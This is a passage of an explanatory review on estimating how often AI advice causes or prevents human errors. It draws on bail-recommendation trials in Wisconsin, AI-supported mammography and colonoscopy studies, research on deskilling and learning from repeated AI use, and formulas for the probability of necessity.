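Marcoccia and colleagues used mistakes that a model had made, but they chose the questions to elicit those mistakes. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the vehicle question wrong but often got the others right. The experiments therefore show what people do with wrong answers but don't measure how often people will encounter them.

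In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases. They did not select for errors, and they kept GPT-4's answers as they were, including the mistakes. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's answers in different formats.

| What the radiologists saw | Cases GPT-4 got wrong | Radiologists' agreement with its wrong diagnoses | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
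|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 of 20 | 25% to 31% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 7 of 20 | 63% to 80% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The ranges in the third column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong, and the ranked-list figures are for its first diagnosis. With two of the formats, radiologists agreed with GPT-4's real errors much less often than Shaw and Nave's participants followed planted ones. Specialists may be harder to mislead about their own work. The high agreement with the ranked list is hard to interpret because GPT-4 was wrong on a different handful of cases in each format, and radiologists may tend to make the same mistakes as GPT-4 on some of those cases.

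A hospital could estimate how much an AI's advice contributes to its radiologists' mistakes by recording the AI's real answers for every case, showing them to a random half of the radiologists, and counting how often the other half make the same mistakes as the AI. It would also have to count how often the other half make different mistakes, because a radiologist misled by the AI might have gotten the diagnosis wrong in another way without it.

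## Trials in courts and hospitals, where the right answer is only partly known

Judges and doctors often don't know the right answer to a case, even afterwards, unlike researchers who use trick questions or past patients. PBS Wisconsin describes a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one over an alleged attack on his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 bail, and the defence asked for release without payment. The commissioner, the judicial officer who runs such hearings, called it "a close call" and released him without payment, in line with a computer-generated recommendation.

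If the man had then committed another crime, the court could have learned that releasing him was a mistake. But if the commissioner had followed a recommendation to keep him in jail, nobody could have known whether he would have been safe to release. So a researcher can't simply count the wrong decisions made with and without the AI.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judging, explains why people in jail might not have behaved like released people with the same age, charges and criminal record. Judges also notice things that aren't in the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Suppose 100 people have identical records, a judge releases 70, and 14 of those 70 (20%) reoffend. If the 30 in jail would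 have reoffended at the same rate, 6 of them would have reoffended and the other 24 detentions were unnecessary. But if the judge was good at spotting dangerous people, perhaps 15 of the 30 would have reoffended.

Judges may also have aims besides preventing crime. A long sentence for someone who is unlikely to reoffend may be meant as punishment, so it isn't necessarily a mistaken prediction. Bail decisions are easier to study, because in some places judges must by law consider only whether the person will flee or reoffend.

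### Measuring a change in errors without counting them all

Ben-Michael and colleagues show how a randomized trial can avoid part of the problem. A computer calculates a recommendation for every case, but the judge sees it only in randomly selected cases. The researchers then score each decision against a single outcome, whether the person would reoffend if released on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Requiring cash bail counts as right if the person would reoffend and wrong otherwise.

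This rule can produce two kinds of error. A risky release is a signature bond for someone who goes on to reoffend. An unnecessary cash bail is one for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The court can observe only the first kind. Here is an invented trial with 1,000 cases in each group.

| | Judge doesn't see the recommendation | Judge sees the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
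| Signature bond, no new crime | 600 | 570 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 300 |

Seeing the recommendation reduced risky releases by 20. To find the change in unnecessary cash bails, the researcher relies on randomization. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Judges who saw the recommendation gave signature bonds to 30 fewer of them, so they must have required cash bail from 30 more. Overall,

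change in errors = change in risky releases − change in safe releases = −20 − (−30) = 10.

The recommendation therefore caused 10 more errors than it prevented. A court that looked only at new crimes would see them fall from 150 to 130 and conclude that the recommendation had helped.

The total number of errors is still unknown, because anywhere from none to all of the 250 cash bails in the first group could be unnecessary. The error rate is therefore between 15% and 40% without the recommendation, and between 16% and 41% with it. The difference is one percentage point however many of those bails were unnecessary.

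This calculation counts both errors equally. If an unnecessary cash bail is only half as bad as a risky release, the change is −20 + 15 = −5, and the recommendation did more good than harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues include the relative weight of the two errors in their formula, so people who disagree about it can each calculate their own answer.

The method also assumes that one case's assignment doesn't affect the next. If judges learn from the recommendations they see and apply what they learn to cases without recommendations, those decisions are no longer unaided. To make the assumption more credible, Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed only people's first arrests in the trial data. They also acknowledge that their scoring rule is limited because it is based only on what would happen on a signature bond. If someone would reoffend with or without cash bail, the rule counts requiring cash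 as right even though it wouldn't prevent the offense.

### The Wisconsin bail trial

Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and made the assessment available in a random half of hearings (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). The lawyers on both sides could also see it, so the trial measures the effect of having the recommendation in the courtroom, including any change in what the lawyers argued.

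Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial. The counts below come from their preprint.

| | Commissioner didn't see the recommendation | Commissioner saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Computer chose cash bail, commissioner a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Computer chose a signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 89 | 70 |
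| Total | 943 | 948 |

Commissioners' decisions matched 75.5% of the recommendations they saw and 69.9% of those they didn't see, so showing the recommendations raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Calculating this effect required a record of the hidden recommendations.

Showing the recommendation produced no statistically significant change in the overall error rate for new crimes, in risky releases or in unnecessary cash bails. The errors it caused and prevented could still have cancelled out, but the small change in decisions limits how many there could have been. Suppose that seeing a recommendation only ever moved decisions towards it, and therefore changed 5.6 decisions in every 100. With only two options, each change either caused an error or prevented one. If the error rate didn't change, the recommendation caused about 2.8 errors per 100 cases and prevented as many. Both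 numbers would be higher if some commissioners reacted against the recommendation, and they would differ if the true change in the error rate wasn't zero.

The final results were similar. Among people with the second-highest score for risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the assessment was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of all people whose hearings included the assessment committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

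They suggest two likely reasons. The scores were poor at predicting who would cause trouble, and cash bail seems to have had little effect on behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would reoffend, for example, on a signature bond but not on a low cash bail. If so, even perfect recommendations could have prevented few crimes. Such recommendations could still have spared people unnecessary cash bail, which is an error whether or not it affects crime.

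### Would the computer have done better alone?

The computer never decided a case in Dane County, but its recorded recommendations show what it would have decided. When it agreed with the commissioner, both were right or both were wrong. When it recommended cash bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond, the person's behaviour showed which of them was right. In 89 cases, the computer recommended a signature bond and a commissioner who hadn't seen the recommendation required cash, so nobody knows how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. The computer could have been right in all 89 cases, if everyone would have stayed out of trouble, or wrong in all of them, if everyone would have reoffended. Between these extremes, the difference between the computer's error rate and the commissioners' varies by 2 × 89 / 943, or about 19 percentage points.

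By the same calculation, the other half of the trial narrows this range to at most about 15 points. Commissioners in that half saw the recommendations and required cash from fewer of the people the computer would have released, so the court learned how more of these people behaved.

| Comparison | What the trial can establish |
|---|---|
| Human with AI and human alone | The difference in error rates |
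| AI alone and human alone | A range for the difference |
| AI alone and human with AI | A range for the difference |
| Error rate of any one of the three | A range |

Even with these ranges, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the computer alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners did. According to the preprint, it would also have made more errors overall if errors are judged by missed court dates or violent crime. If they are judged by new crimes in general, the commissioners were clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a risky release.

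Researchers can apply the method to any system they can run on the old records. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried it on Llama 3, a language model, which would also have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioners did. Much stronger models now exist, and a court could test one the same way before showing anyone its advice.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Some outcomes also stay unknown in cancer screening. A cancer that radiologists miss may cause symptoms later, but doctors treat the cancers that are found, so nobody learns whether those would ever have done harm.

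*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists look for cancers. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

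| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the ratio of 0.88 has a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, but the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sánchez reports from earlier analyses of the trial that the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

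The two sensitivities are percentages of different totals. Each total is the number of known cancers, those found at screening plus the interval cancers, which is about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without. Randomization should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, so chance aside, about 1.2 per 1,000 women in the group without AI had one that nobody had found yet. If all of these cancers would eventually have caused harm, radiologists without AI found only about 63% of cancers (5.0 of 8.0). If none would have, finding them was no benefit, and leaving them out gives sensitivities of about 77% with AI and 74% without. The benefit could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 18 percentage points. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

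The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of advice on a radiologist, because using AI also meant that most examinations had no second reader. Other studies used AI differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, and a Korean study in which it assisted a single reader. The review combines their results with the Swedish ones and finds a detection rate 1.13 times as high with AI (0.83 to 1.55), but advises against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions.

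### Misses behind a net gain

Each Swedish group had about 53,000 women, so the rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. As in the example of the 100 cases, the totals don't show whether the AI caused none of the 82 and prevented 11, or caused 20 and prevented 31.

The AI probably caused some misses. *Performance across different versions* reports that the version used in Sweden gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening in another set of mammograms. A single radiologist would have read the other 13% under the Swedish rule. If that radiologist missed a fifth of them, the rule would lead to between two and three missed cancers per 100, which better detection elsewhere could easily hide.

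A low score or an unmarked image may also reassure the remaining reader. When readers in the eye-tracking experiment had the AI's prompts, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed and searched those images slightly less intensively. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 missed cancers among 60 examinations, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

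The Swedish researchers can learn more by running the AI on the mammograms of women screened without it. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said her team is doing this. They can then compare women screened with and without the AI, separately for low-scoring and high-scoring examinations. If the AI causes misses mainly among low-scoring examinations, gains among high-scoring ones will no longer hide them. The team must use the same version of the AI for both groups, because a newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one.

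Lång's team is also checking whether interval cancers were visible in the original images. This review can show that a radiologist could have found a cancer, but not that two radiologists without AI would have found it.

### Better than people, but often worse than the AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots, and about 85% of the effect sizes concerned decisions between fixed options.

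The second comparison can give a negative result even when the advice prevented more errors than it caused. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 69%. The advice prevented 14 more errors per 100 reviews than it caused. Letting the AI decide would have prevented another 4, but the advice didn't cause those 4 errors. In the same experiment, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was itself right only 73% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task may also be better at judging when to trust it.

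The pattern has continued with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have made mistakes in selecting papers or extracting results, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

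In Goh and colleagues' trial, for example, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, hardly better than those without it, but Sánchez reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. But in the experiments that *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) analyses, people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 24 percentage points on average, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B still raised it by 16. An AI's score alone is therefore a poor guide to how many errors its advice will prevent.

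### Overrides and gradual introductions

Most courts and hospitals introduce AI without a randomized trial, so researchers often have to rely on weaker evidence. One source is overrides, cases where a person decides against the AI's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other judges seem to have given too much weight to poor signals, such as an address in another state.

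Such studies compare the judge's decision with the AI's, which can show whether an override was a mistake but not what the judge would have decided without the AI. Agreement doesn't prove that the AI influenced the judge, because people may agree with most of an AI's recommendations without seeing them, as the hidden recommendations in Dane County show. A judge who distrusts the AI may also do the opposite of what it recommends, so an override doesn't prove that the AI had no influence.

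Researchers also have to estimate outcomes they can't observe because people were detained. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac assumed that people in jail would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same risk score. That assumption is wrong if judges jailed people partly for good reasons that the score left out.

Kleinberg and colleagues instead compared lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 people, of whom 6 reoffend, and a lenient judge with similar cases releases 80, of whom 14 reoffend. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge did, then 8 of the 20 additional people reoffended. This suggests that the strict judge jailed 12 people who would have been safe to release. The comparison works only if cases are assigned to judges at random, and it doesn't show what the 20 people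 whom even the lenient judge jailed would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues tried different assumptions about such people and estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. But their simulated algorithm made the decisions itself. Judges might not follow it if it only gave advice.

Some researchers compare cases just above and just below the score at which a recommendation changes. If people on either side of that cutoff are otherwise alike and nothing else changes there, the recommendation caused any jump in decisions between the two groups. The result applies only to people near the cutoff.

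Others compare courts before and after they introduce a tool, sometimes using courts that adopt it later as controls. They have to assume that, without the tool, the early adopters would have changed in the same way as the rest. That is doubtful if a county adopts a tool as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, which found that the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times as high with risk assessment tools. That would reduce an incarceration rate of 40% to about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the randomized trial in Dane County found no significant change in days in jail.

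In breast screening, the weaker evidence agrees better with the randomized trial. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These differences are close to the 1.4 per 1,000 in the Swedish trial, which makes it more likely that AI caused much of the increase. False positives also fell in Denmark, from 2.39% to 1.63%, but specificity in the Swedish trial was the same with and without AI. The Danish fall might come from a different way of using AI or from something else that changed at the same time.

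## When long use changes what the person would have done alone

Suppose a doctor has used an AI system for two years and it breaks down this morning. She will decide today's cases without its advice, but her decisions may differ from those she would have made if she had never used it. She may have learned from it, as students in the judge-advisor experiments learned what a plausible distance is. She may also be out of practice at something it did for her, or have picked up a wrong rule from it. "Without the AI's advice" can therefore mean without it today or without it ever, and whether the AI caused an error can depend on which we mean.

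### Four effects of repeated use

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) separates an AI's effect on a new user from the effect of long use on that user. For example, doctors' error rates may depend on both whether they have the AI now and whether they used it before.

| | No AI now | AI now |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it before | 20% | 15% |
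| Used it for a long time | 28% | 18% |

Comparing these rates gives four effects. A negative number means fewer errors.

| Effect | Comparison | Change in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use and never assisted | 15 − 20 = −5 points |
| Habituation | Long use and first use | 18 − 15 = +3 points |
| Global | Long use and never assisted | 18 − 20 = −2 points |
| Skilling | AI withdrawn after long use and never assisted | 28 − 20 = +8 points |

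Each comparison uses the same doctors on the same date but with different histories, so it excludes the effect of any experience they would have gained anyway. The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.

Long-term users make 18 errors per 100 cases with the AI and 28 when they lose it, but they would make 20 if they had never had it. The AI therefore prevents 10 errors per 100 cases compared with removing it now, and 2 compared with never having introduced it. A hospital that switches the AI off should expect 10 more errors per 100 cases, at least until its doctors' skills recover, while a hospital whose doctors have never used the AI should expect only 2 fewer in the long run if it adopts it.

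The same choice affects how to classify a single error. Suppose an AI fails to mark a polyp and the doctor misses it. She would also have missed it with the AI switched off that day, because she no longer searches as carefully as she used to. If she had never used the AI, she would have found it. In the example, all 18 errors that long-term users make with the AI might also have happened with it switched off. In that case, today's advice caused none of them, but earlier use could have caused any number from 0 to 18.

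Earlier use of the AI can cause errors even in cases where nobody received advice. The doctors make 28 errors after the AI is withdrawn, but would have made only 20 if they had never used it, so at least 8 of the 28 would not have happened without the earlier use.

A trial that measures only the global effect would also not show that the AI was more useful at first. Wang and Baiocchi point out that the benefit can fade because people have begun to follow the AI uncritically or to ignore it, and suggest interviewing them to find out which. If an AI does harm at first and helps later, Wang and Baiocchi recommend letting people practise with it before using it on real cases.

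*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, some of them done with an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. Among doctors' first three procedures of the day, 49.9% found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) with the AI and 39.4% without it. Among later procedures, 39.9% did with the AI and 40.9% without. Ordinary tiredness would presumably have lowered both rates, so the doctors may have grown weary of the alerts and responded to them less as the day went on.

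### Staggered starts and stops

To measure all four effects, researchers need people with each kind of history at the same time. Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to have the AI throughout the trial, some never to have it, some to start on different dates and some to stop on different dates. They call this a stepped double wedge design. In the fourth month, for example, the doctors who start that month would have the 15% error rate, those who have just stopped 28%, those who have always had the AI 18%, and those who have not yet had it 20%.

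The design needs many participants because it divides them among many schedules. In one set of simulations, people gradually came to agree with the AI more often. If this tendency was strong, the design needed more than about 175 participants to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomizing each case separately. If it was weak, the design needed more than about 3,700. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 participants. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the AI gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial, whereas a chatbot writes free text and may adapt to its user.

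### Spillover between one person's cases

Many researchers randomize each case, so the same doctor has the AI for some patients and not for others. When the doctor decides without the AI, they do so as someone who regularly uses it.

Suppose a trial randomly assigns the doctors in the example to use the AI for half of their patients, and half the exposure produces half the change in their error rates. They would err in 16.5% of cases with the AI (halfway between 15% and 18%) and in 24% without it (halfway between 20% and 28%). We would then estimate that the AI prevents 7.5 errors per 100 cases, almost four times the 2 it prevents in the long run.

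The estimate can be biased even if use of the AI leaves unaided decisions unchanged. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people become more likely to follow the AI the more they use it, whether it is right or wrong. In a long trial, the estimated effect on accuracy then differs from the true global effect by

−(1 − *p*) × (2*m* − 1) × *s*,

where *p* is the share of cases with the AI, *m* the share of its recommendations that are right, and *s* the amount by which constant use would raise agreement with it. If *p* is 0.5, *m* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.2, the result is −0.06, so the trial understates the AI's benefit by 6 percentage points. This AI is usually right, so following it more would make people more accurate, but people who have it only half the time don't come to follow it as much. If mistakes by the same AI instead taught people to ignore it, the trial would overstate its benefit.

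The Wisconsin bail trial randomized by case. Wang and Baiocchi note that an earlier analysis found no evidence of spillover between a judge's cases but may have had too little data to detect it.

Their review covers 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. They found the trials with an AI research tool and checked them by hand. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether its effect changed with use or carried over after the algorithm was removed.

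### Endoscopists before, during and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced an AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021, then used it on some days and not on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without the AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

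With the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. A researcher who looked only at the later months would conclude that the AI raised detection by about 3 percentage points, although detection with the AI was about 3 points lower than before the AI was introduced. That drop could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefit in the same way, because using the AI made doctors worse at the control group's procedures, which they performed without it.

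But more than the AI changed between the two periods that Budzyń and colleagues compared. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed almost twice as many of the procedures studied. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more often male, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as would happen if their earlier results had been partly luck. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, with an average of 0.062 per colonoscopy in the first period and 0.063 in the second.

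Even a real fall might not mean the doctors got worse at their job overall. In a letter published under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with a reliable AI may pay less attention to spotting polyps and more to other tasks, such as inspecting the whole lining of the bowel. They think this is safe only if hospitals maintain doctors' ability to work without the AI, for example through regular sessions with it switched off. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials.

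A Norwegian study found no lasting change. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
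|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' detection fell because they were still using the AI on other days, and that such an effect may disappear once the AI is removed. If so, the 28% error rate in the example might drift back towards 20%.

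This study doesn't rule out skill loss, though. The inexperienced doctors' last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not fall after an AI was introduced, and improved among those who were already good at it. The editorial credits the AI with this improvement, but the doctors might have improved over three years without it. The research team included developers of the AI.

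### Giving up sooner

Researchers can randomize earlier AI use more easily with students and online volunteers. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 while working on a series of problems, and could get the answer just by asking. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

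| | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having it | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with GPT-5 could pass this test without being able to do fractions. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and 6 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before anyone had the AI, and the difference in the share of problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

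These differences are skilling effects, but they don't show that anyone lost an ability. People without GPT-5 had just practised on similar problems and seen the right answer whenever they made a mistake, so the people with GPT-5 may only have missed that practice. Nobody earned more for a right answer or lost anything by skipping, and people might persist longer with a decision that matters to them. People used the AI for only minutes and took the test immediately afterwards, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts, or whether it grows over months of use.

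How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. But participants chose how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that randomized whether about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints and withheld solutions, or without AI. Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores.

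### When use improves unaided decisions

Even an ordinary chatbot can improve what people do without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. A random half could use AI, and about 70% of them did. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students with access got 36.5% of the questions wrong, and the others got 43.7% wrong. A week later the figures were 46.1% and 50.0%. Both groups studied for the same time on average, so longer study does not explain the gain. The gains lasted among students who had mainly asked the AI to explain things and faded among those who had it write for them, although here too the students chose how to use it.

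The largest trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students. It randomly assigned classes to receive AI tools designed by their own instructors either immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most instructors had students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. Some of the gain could have come from the instructors' work redesigning their courses.

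There is less evidence about working professionals, and it is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. They also cite one by Shen and Tamkin, in which software developers who had used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI.

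A person's results with an AI are a poor guide to what they could do alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game in which they tried to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Those with AI held 27 on average, and those without it held 22. In later rounds without AI, the group that had used it had no reliable advantage. Among AI users, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it (correlation of −0.31).

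## The probability that a particular error was due to the advice

Nobody can observe what a particular person would have decided without the AI, so researchers can only estimate the probability that the advice caused that person's error. They do this by comparing the error rates of similar people with and without the advice. Often these rates give only a range for the probability, which may be too wide to show whether the person would probably have been right without the advice.

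### Necessity, sufficiency and the attributable fraction

The probability of necessity is calculated among people who had the advice and erred. It is the share of them who would not have erred without it. If *A* and *U* are again 1 when the aided and unaided decisions are wrong, then

probability of necessity = Pr(*U* = 0, given that the person had the advice and *A* = 1).

In the example of the 100 cases, this probability is 43% if the advice caused 12 of the 28 errors, and zero if it caused none.

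Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, distinguish the probability of necessity from the probability of sufficiency, which is the share of people deciding correctly without the advice who would have erred with it. If the advice causes errors in 12 of the 70 people who are right by themselves, the probability of sufficiency is 17%. Someone who has made a mistake after asking a chatbot wants to know the probability of necessity, while a school deciding whether to give the chatbot to pupils who manage well without it needs the probability of sufficiency. One can be high when the other is low. For example, a chatbot's invented court case may mislead few lawyers (low sufficiency), but those who cite it would rarely have made that mistake otherwise (high necessity).

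Epidemiologists often report a simpler figure, the attributable fraction. If *a* is the error rate with the advice and *u* the error rate without it, then

attributable fraction = (*a* − *u*) / *a* = 1 − 1/(risk ratio),

where the risk ratio is *a*/*u*. In the example, this is (28 − 30)/28, or −7%, even if the advice caused 43% of the errors, because the errors it prevented hide the ones it caused. Zhang and colleagues note that the probability of necessity is never lower than the attributable fraction. Tian and Pearl consider the name a misnomer, because the formula only compares two rates and can't attribute an error to anything without further causal assumptions.

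### What two error rates can show

Suppose a randomized experiment has measured *a* and *u*, and let *c* be the unknown share of all cases in which the advice causes an error. Given *c*, the totals determine every other cell of the table.

| | Unaided decision right | Unaided decision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aided decision right** | 1 − *u* − *c* | *u* − *a* + *c* | 1 − *a* |
| **Aided decision wrong** | *c* | *a* − *c* | *a* |
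| **Total** | 1 − *u* | *u* | 1 |

No cell can be negative. It follows that *c* is at least *a* − *u* and at least zero, and that it can't exceed *a* or 1 − *u*. Dividing by *a*, the share of people who err with the advice, gives the bounds that Pearl published in 1999:

max(0, 1 − *u*/*a*) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − *u*)/*a*).

The lower bound holds because the advice must have caused at least as many errors as the net increase in errors. The upper bound holds because the advice can't have caused more errors than people made with it, or misled more people than would have been right without it. Tian and Pearl show that the error rates with and without advice can't give a narrower range on their own.

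The formula works for good outcomes too. In Ann's aspirin example, the recovery rate is 30% with aspirin and 12% without it. From these rates, Dawid and colleagues calculate a probability of between 60% and 100% that aspirin cured her headache.

Monotonicity, the assumption that the advice never prevents an error, makes the top right cell of the table zero. Then *c* is exactly *a* − *u*, and the range shrinks to its lower end:

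probability of necessity = 1 − *u*/*a* = 1 − 1/(risk ratio).

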